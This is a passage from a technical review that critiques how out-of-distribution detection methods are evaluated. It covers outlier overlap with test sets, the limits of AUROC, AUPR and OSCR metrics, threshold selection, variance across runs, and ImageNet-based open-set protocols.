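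Țifrea and colleagues conclude that methods of this type need training outliers similar to the test outliers, but their results on far unknowns do not fully support this. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, Outlier Exposure reached 97% and the ensemble 92%, even though the training outliers for Outlier Exposure were web photographs, which look little like house numbers.

Their own method instead trains on an unlabelled batch that contains the same unknown classes as the test. It reached 95%, 89% and 81% on the three splits in the table. The test is fair for their intended use, in which a hospital searches each week's X-rays for a new disease and can train on that week's images. A system that must recognize the first case of a disease would need a different test. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* makes the same distinction when it calls a reject class trained on the known outlier distribution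 "an upper bound of sorts".

### Adding a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, made separate outlier datasets part of the test procedure. Their scheme, OD-test, uses one dataset of known inputs and two of outliers:

1. Train a model on the known inputs, for example a classifier for handwritten digits.
2. Use one outlier dataset, such as pictures of clothing, to fit the rule that rejects inputs. For MSP, this means choosing the threshold that best separates digits from clothing.
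3. Measure the accuracy of this rule on new digits and on a different outlier dataset, such as photographs of animals and vehicles.
4. Repeat with all suitable combinations of datasets and average the results.

The test contains equally many known inputs and outliers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual kind of test, where the outliers for fitting and testing come from the same dataset, on 46 pairs of datasets.

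A network trained directly to separate known inputs from outliers changed rank the most. Its accuracy was almost perfect with two datasets but fell to 68% when a third was added. In general, the methods that could adapt most to the first outlier dataset benefited most from the easier two-dataset test. MSP fits only one threshold, so it cannot memorize what the outliers look like.

Other parts of the ranking stayed the same. A method that compares each image with its nearest training image, pixel by pixel, beat both the MSP threshold and an ensemble of networks under either scheme. On larger and more varied images, ODIN was the best method, but its average accuracy was below 80%. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before it applies a threshold to the MSP.

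Shafaei and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure. They trained their two-way network on one outlier dataset at a time, much as Lee and colleagues trained a classifier with house numbers as outliers. The two-way network's failure on a third dataset shows the danger of narrow outliers, but large and varied collections might do better. Shafaei and colleagues recommend using outliers that are as varied as possible.

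OD-test also does not guarantee that the outliers used to fit a rule and those used to test it come from different sources. It includes both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it can fit a rule with one and test it with the other.

### Training on far outliers and testing on near ones

The protocol in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) also separates outliers by type. It uses 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for single-channel series and UEA for multichannel series. Each dataset serves in turn as the known data. Other datasets with the same type of signal, such as heart recordings, count as near unknowns, and the rest count as far unknowns.

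Lunardi and colleagues train only with far outliers when they test on near unknowns, and only with near outliers when they test on far unknowns. They argue that a network could otherwise memorize features of the test datasets, which would inflate its scores.

Under this protocol, plain Outlier Exposure did badly. The table gives the FPR95 on near unknowns, here again the share accepted:

| Training and score | UCR | UEA |
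|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Outlier Exposure, MSP | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Lunardi and colleagues' method without outliers, feature distance | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Lunardi and colleagues' method with outliers, feature distance | 12.6% | 4.9% |

Training on far outliers made MSP worse on near unknowns and made little difference to the new method. In the reverse test, with near outliers and far unknowns, the new method improved on UCR, from 2.1% to 1.9%, but got worse on UEA, from 3.3% to 4.2%. The near outliers were also fewer and less varied, so the reverse test changes more than the distance between outliers and test inputs.

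MSP may be part of the problem, since its AUROC on near unknowns was only about 55% even without outlier training. Lunardi and colleagues also applied different scores to the same network, trained with their method and outliers. MSP accepted 84.6% of near unknowns, while a distance between features accepted 4.9%. Outlier Exposure might have done better with a different score. The results include no comparison with training and testing on near outliers, so they do not show how much the stricter separation lowers the scores.

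Data preparation could still give the network a shortcut. To fit a series into a network built for another dataset, Lunardi and colleagues change its length and, if it has too few channels, copy existing ones. The network could then recognize both the training outliers and the test unknowns by their duplicate channels, even if the two contain completely different types of signal.

### Known classes and outliers from the same collection

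The opposite approach is to take the outliers from the same source as the known classes. The network then cannot use differences between sources during training, so it has to learn what distinguishes the classes themselves. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that outliers usually come from a different dataset than the known inputs, and describes a benchmark, SCOOD, that mixes pictures of known classes into the outlier data. A network then has to separate known classes from outliers by what the pictures show.

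*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced RecOE, includes a same-source experiment with 100 classes of ImageNet-1K as the known classes and 800 others as outliers. The test inputs are nature photographs, textures and scenes from four other datasets. Plain Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 85.8%. RecOE lowered the FPR95 to 63.6%, but it also lowered the AUROC to 80.8%.

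The paper takes this as evidence that RecOE does not depend solely on a varied outlier collection. But each method does better on one of the two scores, and with no result for a network trained without outliers, the experiment cannot show whether either method helped. The main experiment cannot serve as a baseline because it has 1,000 known classes instead of 100.

The test is also less independent than it seems, because the outliers and test inputs probably share classes even though they come from different collections. The experiment used four fifths of ImageNet-1K's classes as outliers, and ImageNet-1K has classes for seashores, coral reefs and hay, which also occur in the usual selection from Places. The 100 classes left over would have been useful to add to the test, since they come from the same source as the training images but weren't used in training. Some ImageNet protocols do reserve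 separate classes for the outliers and the unknown inputs.

### Known objects in the unknown set

A test can also fail because its "unknown" inputs belong to known classes. The time-series archives contain two datasets, FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, that appear to differ only in the number of training examples. Both have two classes and 2,850 test series of the same length. Lunardi and colleagues' protocol treats every dataset other than the training one as unknown, so a detector trained on one Freezer dataset would have to reject series from the same classes in the other.

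Image benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random pictures from each of several datasets that researchers use as unknown inputs for ImageNet-1K. In three of the datasets, more than half of the pictures showed an object from a known class. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a known object also appears in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra in a picture from the texture class "striped".

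These errors limit the AUROC that a good detector can reach. Let $p$ be the share of supposedly unknown pictures that show a known class, and suppose the detector scores them just like the known test pictures. It then ranks only half of the pairs that include them in the "correct" order. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly,

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{p}{2}$$

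At the threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures, it also accepts 95% of these mislabelled ones, so its FPR95 is at least $0.95p$. The measured shares give the following limits:

| Test set | Pictures with known objects | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 73.3% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
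| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

The errors also make detectors look more alike. If two detectors have AUROCs of 90% and 80% on the truly unknown pictures in Places, their AUROCs on the full set are about 66% and 62%.

Published results can exceed these limits, because real detectors do not treat the mislabelled pictures like ordinary known ones. RecOE reaches an AUROC of 85.7% on Places, apparently with the same selection of pictures. Even if it ranked every true unknown correctly, it must have scored the mislabelled pictures as more outlying than the known test pictures in at least 76% of pairs. It may have missed known objects in the background or responded to other differences between Places and ImageNet. Either way, rejecting pictures that contain known objects raises its score on this test.

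Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein give an example of how this can penalize a better classifier. In a picture of an empty desert road, a strong network confidently recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker network did not recognize the pole, had low confidence and got credit for detecting an unknown input. When the researchers removed such pictures from Places, the FPR95 of a strong network fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with a score based on feature distances. The pictures had therefore made the second score's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

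Outlier training may make the problem worse, because outliers for ImageNet-1K networks often come from the rest of the larger ImageNet collection. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also inspected a test set of 1,000 classes drawn at random from that collection, none nominally overlapping with ImageNet-1K, and found known objects in 32.1% of the pictures. If the training outliers contain a similar share, the network learns to be uncertain about known objects in some pictures, and this raises its score on a test set with the same errors. None of the experiments described here measures the size of this effect.

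NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is meant as a cleaner test. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and every picture was checked for known objects. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that the collection contains than with the others. For example, a detector with such pretraining accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals as known, mostly confusing them with sea lions, although the larger collection has a class for fur seals. Shared classes could matter more in outlier training, because it teaches the network to reject pictures of those classes, whereas pretraining teaches it to treat them as members of a class.

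*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) offers a quicker check for errors of this kind. It flags a supposedly unknown class if a linear classifier trained with labels can separate it almost perfectly from the known classes, but detectors that see only known data have an AUROC below 65%. This combination suggests that the network had trained on the class as a known one. In controlled tests, the check found 18 of 20 such leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It would probably miss test classes that leaked into the training outliers, because that kind of leak would make detection look unusually good.

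Even a clean test set covers only some of the possible unknown inputs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein chose NINCO's classes by hand because, as they point out, no one can randomly sample the concepts that might turn up in use.

### A checklist for an independent test

- Remove exact and near copies of test images from the outliers, then look for shared classes, including those with different names. Report results separately for test classes that have no counterpart among the outliers.
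- Include some unknown classes from the same source as the known ones, so that differences between collections cannot give them away. Also include unknown inputs from sources that had no part in training.
- Crop, resize and compress the known inputs, outliers and test inputs in the same way.
- Inspect random samples of both the outliers and the test inputs for known objects. With 400 pictures, the estimated share is accurate to within about five percentage points.
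- Choose the settings and the threshold with a separate set of outliers that is not part of the test.
- Compare the result with the same network and score without outlier training, and report every test set as well as the average.

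## What do the usual scores hide?

In 2018 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, Outlier Exposure raised a CIFAR-100 network's average AUROC from 73.1% to 87.9%, a gain of 14.8 points. The gain was smaller on five of the eight test sets, including one where it was close to zero.

### Averages over test sets

| Test inputs | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
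| Gaussian noise | 64.7% | 95.7% | 31.0 |
| Blobs (computer-generated shapes) | 75.3% | 97.2% | 21.9 |
| Rademacher noise (only two extreme pixel values) | 79.4% | 93.0% | 13.6 |
| House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% | 15.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 70.7% | 83.4% | 12.7 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 74.2% | 86.5% | 12.3 |
| Textures | 73.8% | 84.8% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 0.3 |

The first three sets are artificial, and their average gain is (31.0 + 21.9 + 13.6)/3 = 22.2 points. The other five contain natural images, and their average gain is (15.5 + 12.7 + 12.3 + 11.0 + 0.3)/5 = 10.4 points. The average over all eight sets is 14.8 points. The artificial sets are three eighths of the test but contribute 56% of the total gain.

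The false alarm rate differs in the same way. At thresholds that catch 95% of the outliers, it averages 13.8% on the artificial sets and 53.3% on the natural ones, for an overall average of 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the AUPR even fell, from 34.3% to 32.6%.

The ordinary network detected Gaussian noise worst, so noise left the most room for improvement. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) also found that ordinary CIFAR-100 networks tended to do worse on noise than on new classes from CIFAR-100. Noise is a reasonable test for a system whose camera might fail, but the results are little evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar objects.

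An average can also make a method look worse than it is on natural images. After Outlier Exposure, the Tiny ImageNet network had an average AUROC of 92.2%, with 99.2% on the natural sets and 80.5% on the artificial ones.

### When unknown inputs are rare

For CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure reduced the average false alarm rate to 9.5% at thresholds that catch 95% of the outliers. Suppose a system with these rates receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them outliers. It catches 95 of the outliers and wrongly flags about 940 of the other 9,900 inputs, so only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

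This problem does not show up in AUROC, which does not depend on how common unknown inputs are. AUPR does depend on that, but it reflects only the ratio used in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used one unknown input for every five known ones. At that ratio, the same detector would produce about 1,580 true alarms and 790 false ones per 10,000 inputs, so its precision would be 67% instead of 9%.

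The general relation is

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{unknown inputs}}{\text{known inputs}} \times \frac{\text{share of unknown inputs caught}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

If outliers drop from one per five known inputs to one per 99, the ratio of true to false alarms is divided by 19.8. A precision of 90% then becomes 31%, and a precision of 99% becomes 83%. Two detectors that look almost equally good in the 2018 test could therefore differ greatly when unknown inputs are rare. The old AUPR alone is not enough to calculate the new one, because the conversion requires the precision at every point on the curve.

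Recent papers differ on whether to prefer AUROC or AUPR. *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes AUPR as more suitable when outliers are rare, because AUROC can then look too optimistic. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main score and AUPR as a secondary one, because AUPR changes with the share of outliers in the test. AUPR is more informative than AUROC only if that share is roughly the same as in the intended use.

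### The case for OSCR curves

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the OSCR curve because they found fault with the existing alternatives. One was the accuracy-confidence curve, which shows how accurate a classifier's predictions are above each confidence threshold. Unknown inputs count as an extra class, so accepting one is an error. They raised three objections:

- The result depends on how many unknown inputs the test contains. Suppose a classifier accepts and correctly labels 900 known inputs, and also accepts 10% of the unknown ones. With 1,000 unknown inputs, its accuracy on accepted inputs is 90%. With 10,000, it is 47%, although the classifier is the same.
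- A confidence of 0.9 can mean different things for different algorithms, so comparing them at the same confidence is not meaningful.
- Rescaling the scores changes the curve. When Dhamija and colleagues squared the scores of an existing method, its curve appeared to improve, although squaring leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged.

They also objected to summarizing a precision-recall curve by its area. In data from an advertising competition, the algorithm with the largest area was best at almost no level of recall. Two others had equal areas, but only one could reach a precision above 0.5. A user has to choose one point on the curve, and the area does not show which algorithm is best there.

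The OSCR curve avoids the three problems with accuracy-confidence curves. It measures known and unknown inputs separately, so their ratio does not affect the curve. It also compares algorithms at equal false positive rates instead of equal confidence, and squaring the scores does not change it.

Dhamija and colleagues emphasize low false positive rates, which suits the object detectors that motivated their work. If a photograph yields 1,000 regions with no known object, a false positive rate of one in ten means 100 false detections, and a rate of one in a thousand means only one.

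When unknown inputs are rare, a threshold that accepts very few of them can be a poor choice. With the scaled Objectosphere score, the CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 66.5% of known images when it accepted one in ten unknown CIFAR-100 images, but only 25.8% when it accepted one in a thousand. With 9,900 known inputs and 100 unknown ones, the stricter threshold would reject about ten more unknown inputs but lose about 4,000 correct classifications. *C2AE* (2019), an open-set method based on reconstructing images, accordingly includes the probability of an unknown input in its formula for the threshold with the fewest errors.

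### Limits of the OSCR curve

Measuring very low false positive rates requires many unknown images. The lowest rate in the 2018 table by Dhamija and colleagues is one in ten thousand. At that rate, the entropic loss kept 71.4% of the digits and the Objectosphere loss kept 73.5%, while ordinary training and the reject class kept none. But each of these figures depends on a threshold that lets through only about one Devanagari character. The table has no entry at this rate for the 4,500 CIFAR-100 images, where one in ten thousand would be less than half an image.

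The number of unknown images a system accepts varies between random samples by roughly its square root, so an expected count of 1 is uncertain by about 100%, and an expected count of 100 by about 10%. Measuring an acceptance rate of one in ten thousand to within about 10% would therefore take a million images, enough to expect 100 acceptances. Even if a system accepts none of 4,500 images, its true acceptance rate on such images could plausibly be as high as one in 1,500.

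Some curves also stop before they reach low false positive rates. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) found that some methods give many inputs a score that the computer rounds to exactly 1. No threshold can separate these inputs, so if they include 2% of the unknown inputs, the false positive rate cannot go below 2% unless the method rejects everything.

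This is one reason Network Agnostophobia rejects the area under the OSCR curve as a summary, although other papers report it. The curves cover different ranges, so their areas are not comparable. The area also hides the operating point and gives low false positive rates hardly any weight. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, all false positive rates below 0.01 together contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

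AUROC can also rank the wrong method higher. In one of Bisgin and colleagues' tests, the known classes were dogs, the training outliers were other four-legged animals, and the unknown inputs included vehicles, devices and food. The table compares two scores, the largest logit and OpenMax. OpenMax lowers a class's probability when an input's features are unusually far from that class's average.

| Training and score | AUROC | Correct at 1 in 1,000 | Correct at 1 in 100 | Correct at 1 in 10 |
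|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, largest logit | 96.9% | 14.2% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| Reject class, largest logit | 96.8% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| Entropic Open-Set, largest logit | 97.9% | 21.1% | 49.6% | 67.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set, OpenMax | 95.4% | 36.2% | 58.6% | 67.2% |

The last method has the lowest AUROC of the four but is clearly the best at low false positive rates. The first two have almost the same AUROC, but at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, one keeps six times as many correct classifications as the other.

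In object detection, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out, AUROC and FPR95 also fail to register unknown objects that the detector overlooks entirely.

### Choosing a threshold

AUROC and AUPR are convenient because they require no threshold, but a deployed system needs one. The original form of FPR95 uses a threshold, but sets a new one for each test set using the outliers to be detected. The 9.5% false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 is an average over eight of these thresholds, with individual rates ranging from 0.5% for Rademacher noise to 28.0% for CIFAR-100 pictures. A system that must catch 95% of every kind of outlier has to use the strictest threshold, so its false alarm rate is about 28%.

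Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two existing CIFAR-10 detectors with a single threshold: ODIN, and SNGP, which is designed to preserve distances between inputs. They chose the threshold in two ways. The first was to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images. The second used CIFAR-100 as validation outliers and set the threshold so that the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged equalled the share of outliers missed.

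| Detector and source of threshold | Known images flagged | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, CIFAR-10 only | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, with CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, CIFAR-10 only | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, with CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With the first threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of one kind of unknown input and half of another. No one could have predicted this difference from the CIFAR-10 data. With the second threshold, ODIN caught more of every kind but raised three to four times as many false alarms.

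Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also proposed a score that rewards detectors for leaving a wide gap between the two groups, so that a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. They acknowledge that rescaling a detector's outputs changes this score, the same weakness Dhamija and colleagues criticized in accuracy-confidence curves.

Known inputs are enough to control false alarms. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure that keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit with high probability, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a simple bound. If a threshold flags a share $q$ of $m$ separate known inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true false alarm rate is at most

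$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For $q$ = 5% and $\delta$ = 5%, the limit is 9.3% with 1,000 inputs and 6.4% with 10,000. It applies as long as later known inputs come from the same distribution.

Both this paper and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) note that such control does not extend to missed outliers, because the known data don't limit what unknown inputs can look like. If unknown inputs have the same distribution of scores as known ones, a threshold that flags 5% of known inputs also flags only 5% of unknown ones. It flags fewer if the unknown inputs look more normal than the known ones.

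Any guarantee on the share of unknown inputs caught therefore needs an assumption about those inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), whose authors include Hendrycks and Dietterich, gives such a guarantee, but only if the unknown inputs come from a well-defined distribution. It doesn't cover inputs that nobody can describe in advance.

Even the false alarm rate can depend on the size of the validation sample. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examined intrusion detection systems that set the alarm threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless validation inputs. With $N$ such inputs, the expected false alarm rate is $1/(N+1)$. Using only part of one system's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the model and the test scores stayed the same.

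### Variation across training runs

Retraining the same network with different random initial weights and a different order of examples can change its results. Results also vary by chance in tests that split one dataset into known and unknown classes, because some splits are harder than others. Researchers usually average over at most five splits.

Kirchheim and colleagues tested whether five runs are enough to tell which detection method is best. They ran five methods, none trained on outliers, 1,000 times each on several datasets, with new random splits. They then drew five of these runs per method, noted which method had the best average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Three of the methods each had a substantial chance of having the best average. On Tiny ImageNet, scored by AUPR with outliers as the positive class, every method, including plain MSP, had the best average in more than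 15% of the draws.

They also counted how many runs a standard statistical test needed to detect a difference in AUROC between two methods. Five or fewer runs were enough in only six comparisons, and even 1,000 runs were not enough in several others. Much of the variation came from the class splits, so comparing methods on identical splits should take fewer runs. But when they kept the same split on MNIST and changed only the random seed, the AUROC still varied considerably.

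*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that the random seed did not affect its results. For text, however, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) found that performance depended on the seed and on how long the model had trained, while most earlier comparisons had used a single model. Because this variation differs so much between experiments, a small gain means little unless the paper reports the spread of its results.

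Neither 2018 paper shows this spread in its results tables, although Hendrycks and colleagues averaged ten runs. Recent work still often uses few runs. For example, the OSCR curves in *SmoothOperator* (2026) are based on three.

### What an average over chosen datasets can mean

More training runs make an average more precise, but they do not make the test sets more representative. AUROC is calculated from random pairs of known and unknown inputs, so the average over eight sets equals the AUROC for a mixture in which each set supplies one eighth of the unknown inputs. The 87.9% for CIFAR-100 therefore measures performance when three eighths of the unknown inputs are noise or computer-generated shapes.

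The gain from Outlier Exposure depends on the mixture of unknown inputs. If half of them resembled CIFAR-10 and the rest came equally from the other four natural sets, the gain would be 6.6 points instead of 14.8. For any mixture of the eight sets, it would be between 0.3 and 31.0 points. This range doesn't apply to inputs unlike all eight, for which the gain could be negative.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) assembled a much larger collection of 200 datasets, including satellite images, butterflies and cracks in surfaces. On 150 of them, the AUROC of ODIN with a CIFAR-10 network ranged from about 57% to 100%. Faces, drones and monkeys were among the hardest to detect, perhaps because they resemble the cats, dogs and airplanes in CIFAR-10.

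The ranking also depends on the known classes. Pictures of leaves were easy for the CIFAR-10 network to detect but very hard for one trained on clothing. With MSP at the 95% threshold, a clothing classifier accepted 30% of unknown inputs on average, a CIFAR-100 classifier 87% and a medical image classifier 96%, although all three classified known inputs about equally well. A good average for one classifier is therefore weak evidence that another will detect unknown inputs well.

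Even 200 datasets are not a random sample of what a system might meet, because they include only what people collected and published. Zhang, Deng and Zheng therefore also tried to estimate a detector's performance after deployment from its scores on unlabelled inputs. If the scores form two well-separated groups, the detector is probably working well. They fitted this relationship on 150 datasets and predicted the AUROC on the other 50 with a typical error of about four points. The method needs a batch that already contains unknown inputs, and the relationship was strong only when neither group outnumbered the other by more than ten to one. A system with 1% unknown inputs is well outside that range.

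## Do the gains hold on larger and harder benchmarks?

On the small images of CIFAR-10, training on outliers improves nearly every score. With larger images and more classes, the gains are usually smaller and sometimes disappear. There are several possible causes, each with a different remedy: the unknown inputs may be harder to tell from the known ones, the training outliers may not suit the task, or a network trained without outliers may be a stronger baseline than it was in 2018.

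### Three tests built from ImageNet

In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) took the known classes, training outliers and unknown classes all from ImageNet-1K, so a network cannot detect the unknown classes from differences between datasets. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, to control how similar the three groups are.

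| Test | Known classes | Outlier classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 breeds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals, such as foxes and zebras | 166 things that are not animals, such as vehicles and food |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other animals, such as wolves, bears and toy dogs |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes, such as Chihuahua | 97 mixed classes, such as beagle | 164 mixed classes, such as Pekinese |

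For each test, they trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in three ways: on the known classes only, with a reject class, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss. The next table gives the share of known pictures that each network classified correctly when it accepted one unknown picture in ten:

| Test | Ordinary network | Reject class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 54.9% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
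| P2 | 44.3% | 33.9% | 47.6% |
| P3 | 54.0% | 54.3% | 56.8% |

The entropic loss gained about 12 points in P1, where the unknown classes look least like the known ones. Its score there was close to the highest it could reach, because it classified only 68.4% of the dogs correctly even without a threshold. It gained about three points in each of the other two tests. P2 has only 1,500 test pictures of known classes, so the gain there is about 50 pictures, and the paper gives no measure of variation across training runs.

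The loss did make the networks much less confident. In P3, the reported confidence values imply that the average MSP on unknown pictures fell from 77% to 32%. The result in the table barely improved, partly because the average probability of the correct class on known pictures also fell, from 77% to 68%. In addition, the threshold depends on the most confident tenth of the unknown pictures, and many unknown pictures still received a very high probability despite the lower average.

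### Harder unknowns or poor transfer

The same tests include new pictures of the outlier classes, which show how well a network rejects the kinds of object it trained on. Bisgin and colleagues reported results for both groups, using networks trained in the same three ways. These are the shares of known pictures classified correctly with MSP, again at a false positive rate of one in ten:

| Test | Outlier classes: ordinary | Outlier classes: entropic | Unknown classes: ordinary | Unknown classes: entropic |
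|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 44.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| P2 | 33.9% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 47.6% |
| P3 | 43.3% | 65.6% | 54.0% | 56.8% |

The entropic loss gained between 22 and 27 points on new pictures of the outlier classes in every test. Its gain on the unknown classes was about half as large in P1, but only about an eighth as large in P2 and P3.

The difficulty of the unknown classes does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the ordinary networks rejected them more easily than the outlier classes in all three tests. In P2, for example, the ordinary network kept 44.0% of the known pictures when tested with unknown classes and 33.9% with outlier classes. If difficulty were the main obstacle, the gain should have been smallest on the outlier classes.

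The networks seem to have learned what the outlier classes in training look like. A network can learn to recognize a beagle without learning how a Chihuahua differs from a Pekinese. P3 had 97 outlier classes from the same broad categories as the unknown classes, so neither a lack of variety among the outliers nor a large difference between them and the unknown classes obviously explains this.

Similarity still matters, since far more of the gain carried over in P1. But the size of the gain in P1 also depends on how the ordinary network was trained and scored.

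### Stopping the ordinary network earlier

Networks tend to become more confident the longer they train, including on unknown inputs. Palechor and colleagues therefore proposed a way to choose the best epoch. For a network without a reject class, their validation score is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,\overline{p_y}\;+\;\Big(1+\frac{1}{K}-\overline{\text{MSP}}\Big)\right]$$

where $\overline{p_y}$ is the average probability of the correct class on known pictures and $\overline{\text{MSP}}$ is the average MSP on outliers. The score reaches its maximum of 1 if the network is certain and correct on every known picture and gives equal probabilities for every outlier.

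In P1, this score selected the ordinary network from epoch 20 of 120. The table compares the last epoch with the selected one, at false positive rates of one in a hundred and one in ten:

| Test and rate | Ordinary, last | Ordinary, selected | Entropic, last | Entropic, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, 1 in 100 | 32.6% | 54.3% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| P1, 1 in 10 | 54.9% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
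| P2, 1 in 100 | 18.9% | 13.4% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| P2, 1 in 10 | 44.3% | 38.4% | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| P3, 1 in 100 | – | 23.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| P3, 1 in 10 | 54.0% | 50.9% | 56.8% | 58.5% |

With early stopping, the ordinary network slightly outperformed the entropic loss in P1 at one in a hundred. At one in ten, the entropic loss's lead shrank from twelve points to two. The ordinary network's average MSP on unknown pictures rose from about 10% at epoch 20 to 54% at epoch 120, so most of its disadvantage developed late in training.

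Early stopping made the ordinary network worse in P2, and in P3 at a rate of one in ten. It helped in P3 at a rate of one in a hundred, because the fully trained network gave so many unknown pictures the highest possible score that no threshold could reach that rate.

The early-stopped network never trained on pictures from the outlier classes, but the validation score used to choose its epoch includes them. In P1, using 17,420 outlier pictures only to choose the epoch worked nearly as well as training on 69,680 of them. Bisgin and colleagues took all their networks from epoch 120, so their P1 comparison uses the weaker version of the ordinary network.

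### Better scores for the same network

MSP is also a weak way to score many networks. Bisgin and colleagues combined each kind of training with five scoring methods. Besides MSP, the largest logit and OpenMax, they used two others:

- The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) estimates from the distances between training pictures of different classes how likely a new picture is to belong to each class.
- PROSER fine-tunes the network with extra outputs for unknown inputs. Its training examples for these outputs are blends of features from two known classes, so it needs no collected outliers.

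The table gives correct classifications at a false positive rate of one in ten on the unknown classes:

| Score | P1: ordinary | P1: entropic | P2: ordinary | P2: entropic | P3: ordinary | P3: entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.9% | 66.7% | 44.0% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| Largest logit | 65.6% | 67.3% | 50.1% | 49.7% | 51.9% | 55.7% |
| OpenMax | 61.6% | 67.2% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 57.4% |
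| EVM | 58.9% | 60.4% | 45.2% | 42.3% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| PROSER | 58.5% | 68.7% | 47.4% | 50.2% | 51.8% | 55.7% |

The entropic loss improved 13 of the 15 pairs, which supports Bisgin and colleagues' conclusion that it helps almost all scoring methods. But the advantage is much smaller when each network uses its best score, at about three points in P1 and P3 and practically zero in P2. In P1, replacing MSP with the largest logit improved the ordinary network by almost 11 points, nearly as much as retraining it with the entropic loss.

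Choosing the best score from a table of test results gives an optimistic estimate of performance for both networks. OpenMax, EVM and PROSER also have settings that Bisgin and colleagues tuned on validation images of the known and outlier classes. The largest logit has no settings, but it did worse than MSP for both networks in P3, so nobody could rely on it for an untested dataset.

Outlier training had a clearer advantage in P1 at stricter thresholds. With OpenMax and a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the entropic network classified 36.2% of known pictures correctly, compared with 27.9% for the ordinary network.

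The gap between outlier classes and unknown ones remained even with better scores. With PROSER, the entropic network kept 58.7% of known pictures in P2 when tested against outlier classes and 50.2% against unknown classes. In P3, the figures were 64.0% and 55.7%.

### Near and far unknowns in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5, including four that train on outliers. They required that the training outliers and test inputs share no classes. To get training outliers for CIFAR, they took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 related to CIFAR's classes, and called the remaining 597 TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, where the known classes are 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, they used the other 800 as outliers.

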